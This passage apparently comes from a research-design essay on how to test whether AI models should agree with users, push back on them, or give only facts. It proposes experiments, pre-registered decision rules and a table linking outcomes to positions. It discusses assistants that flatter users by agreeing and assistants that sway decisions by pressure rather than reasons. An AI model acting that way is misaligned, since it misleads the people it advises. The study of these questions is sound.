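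The "productive" label was also a model's judgement, based only on the conversation. If an assistant talked someone out of a sound investment and she thanked it for clearing things up, the model would probably label the conversation productive. The researchers refined the model's instructions until its labels matched their own on ten sample conversations for each type of label. Those samples came from a different dataset, and the researchers couldn't check the labels against the Claude conversations.

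Logs show what happens in conversations and how often. Shao and colleagues found that users tried to solve the problem themselves in 78.7% of conversations with friction, for instance by correcting the model or supplying what was missing. A developer could use similar data to choose realistic decisions for an experiment, or to see which subjects most often lead to arguments. But logs don't show what a user decided after closing the chat, whether the decision was right, or what she would have done without the assistant. Shao and colleagues also couldn't tell when someone had given up on a chat and left, which is one of the main things a developer of a critical assistant would need to know.

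A company could solve part of this problem by randomly assigning consenting users to versions of its assistant that disagree more or less often. It could then use its logs to see whether pushback causes people to come back less often. To learn whether pushback improves their decisions, the company would still have to follow up with them.

### Results that would favour each position

Researchers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before collecting data. One condition is better than another if the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excludes zero. Two conditions are about equal if the 90% interval lies entirely within 2.5 points of zero. If both criteria are met, one condition is better but by too little to matter much, and if neither is met, the comparison is inconclusive.

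| Position | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Assistants should oppose everyone | Unconditional pushback beats facts only and informed pushback |
| Assistants should object when they have reason to | Informed pushback beats facts only and unconditional pushback |
| Assistants should inform without taking sides | Facts only beats no AI, and each kind of pushback is about equal to facts only or worse |
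| Agreement does little harm | Agreement is about equal to facts only |
| People should decide without AI | No AI beats every assistant |
| People and AI should judge separately | The average of their separate judgements beats every assistant |
| Pushback only seems rigorous | People rate pushback as more rigorous than facts only, but its accuracy is about equal or lower |

More than one position could turn out to be right. For example, an assistant that gives informed pushback might beat every other assistant and still lose to the average of separate judgements. A developer who wants people to talk to the assistant would then choose informed pushback, while a hospital that only wants accurate diagnoses might have its doctors record their own opinions before seeing the AI's.

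The first position should have to pass an extra test. On the third of questions that people most often get right, opposing everyone should do no worse than giving only the facts. Otherwise, it could win overall just because the experiment happened to include many hard questions. Researchers should report all results by question difficulty so that developers can apply them to the questions their own users ask.

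### Decisions without a right answer

Researchers could give participants a realistic version of a choice that can't be graded as right or wrong, such as whether a woman should put her savings into her friend's restaurant, and measure several things that bear on how well they decide.

The simplest measure is whether participants understood what they were choosing. Researchers could test this with a short quiz that includes a question about who would owe the restaurant's debts if it failed. Participants would also rank their priorities before using the assistant, such as keeping their savings safe, helping the friend and making money. Judges would then rate how well each choice fitted the participant's ranking, knowing the facts but not which assistant the participant had used. This standard is imperfect because a good conversation might change someone's priorities, so researchers should ask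 for the ranking again afterwards and report how often it changed.

A week later, participants would make the same choice again without the assistant. If those who changed their minds after the assistant disagreed tend to return to their initial leaning, while those who changed their minds after seeing only the facts do not, the disagreement probably worked more by pressure than by reasons. Researchers should also check whether an assistant moves people away from whichever option they were leaning towards, which would change many decisions without necessarily improving them.

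The rule for these decisions should be more modest than the rule for the others. An assistant does better than no AI if people understand the choice better after using it and their choices fit their priorities at least as well. If two assistants do equally well on both measures, developers can reasonably let users have the one they like more.
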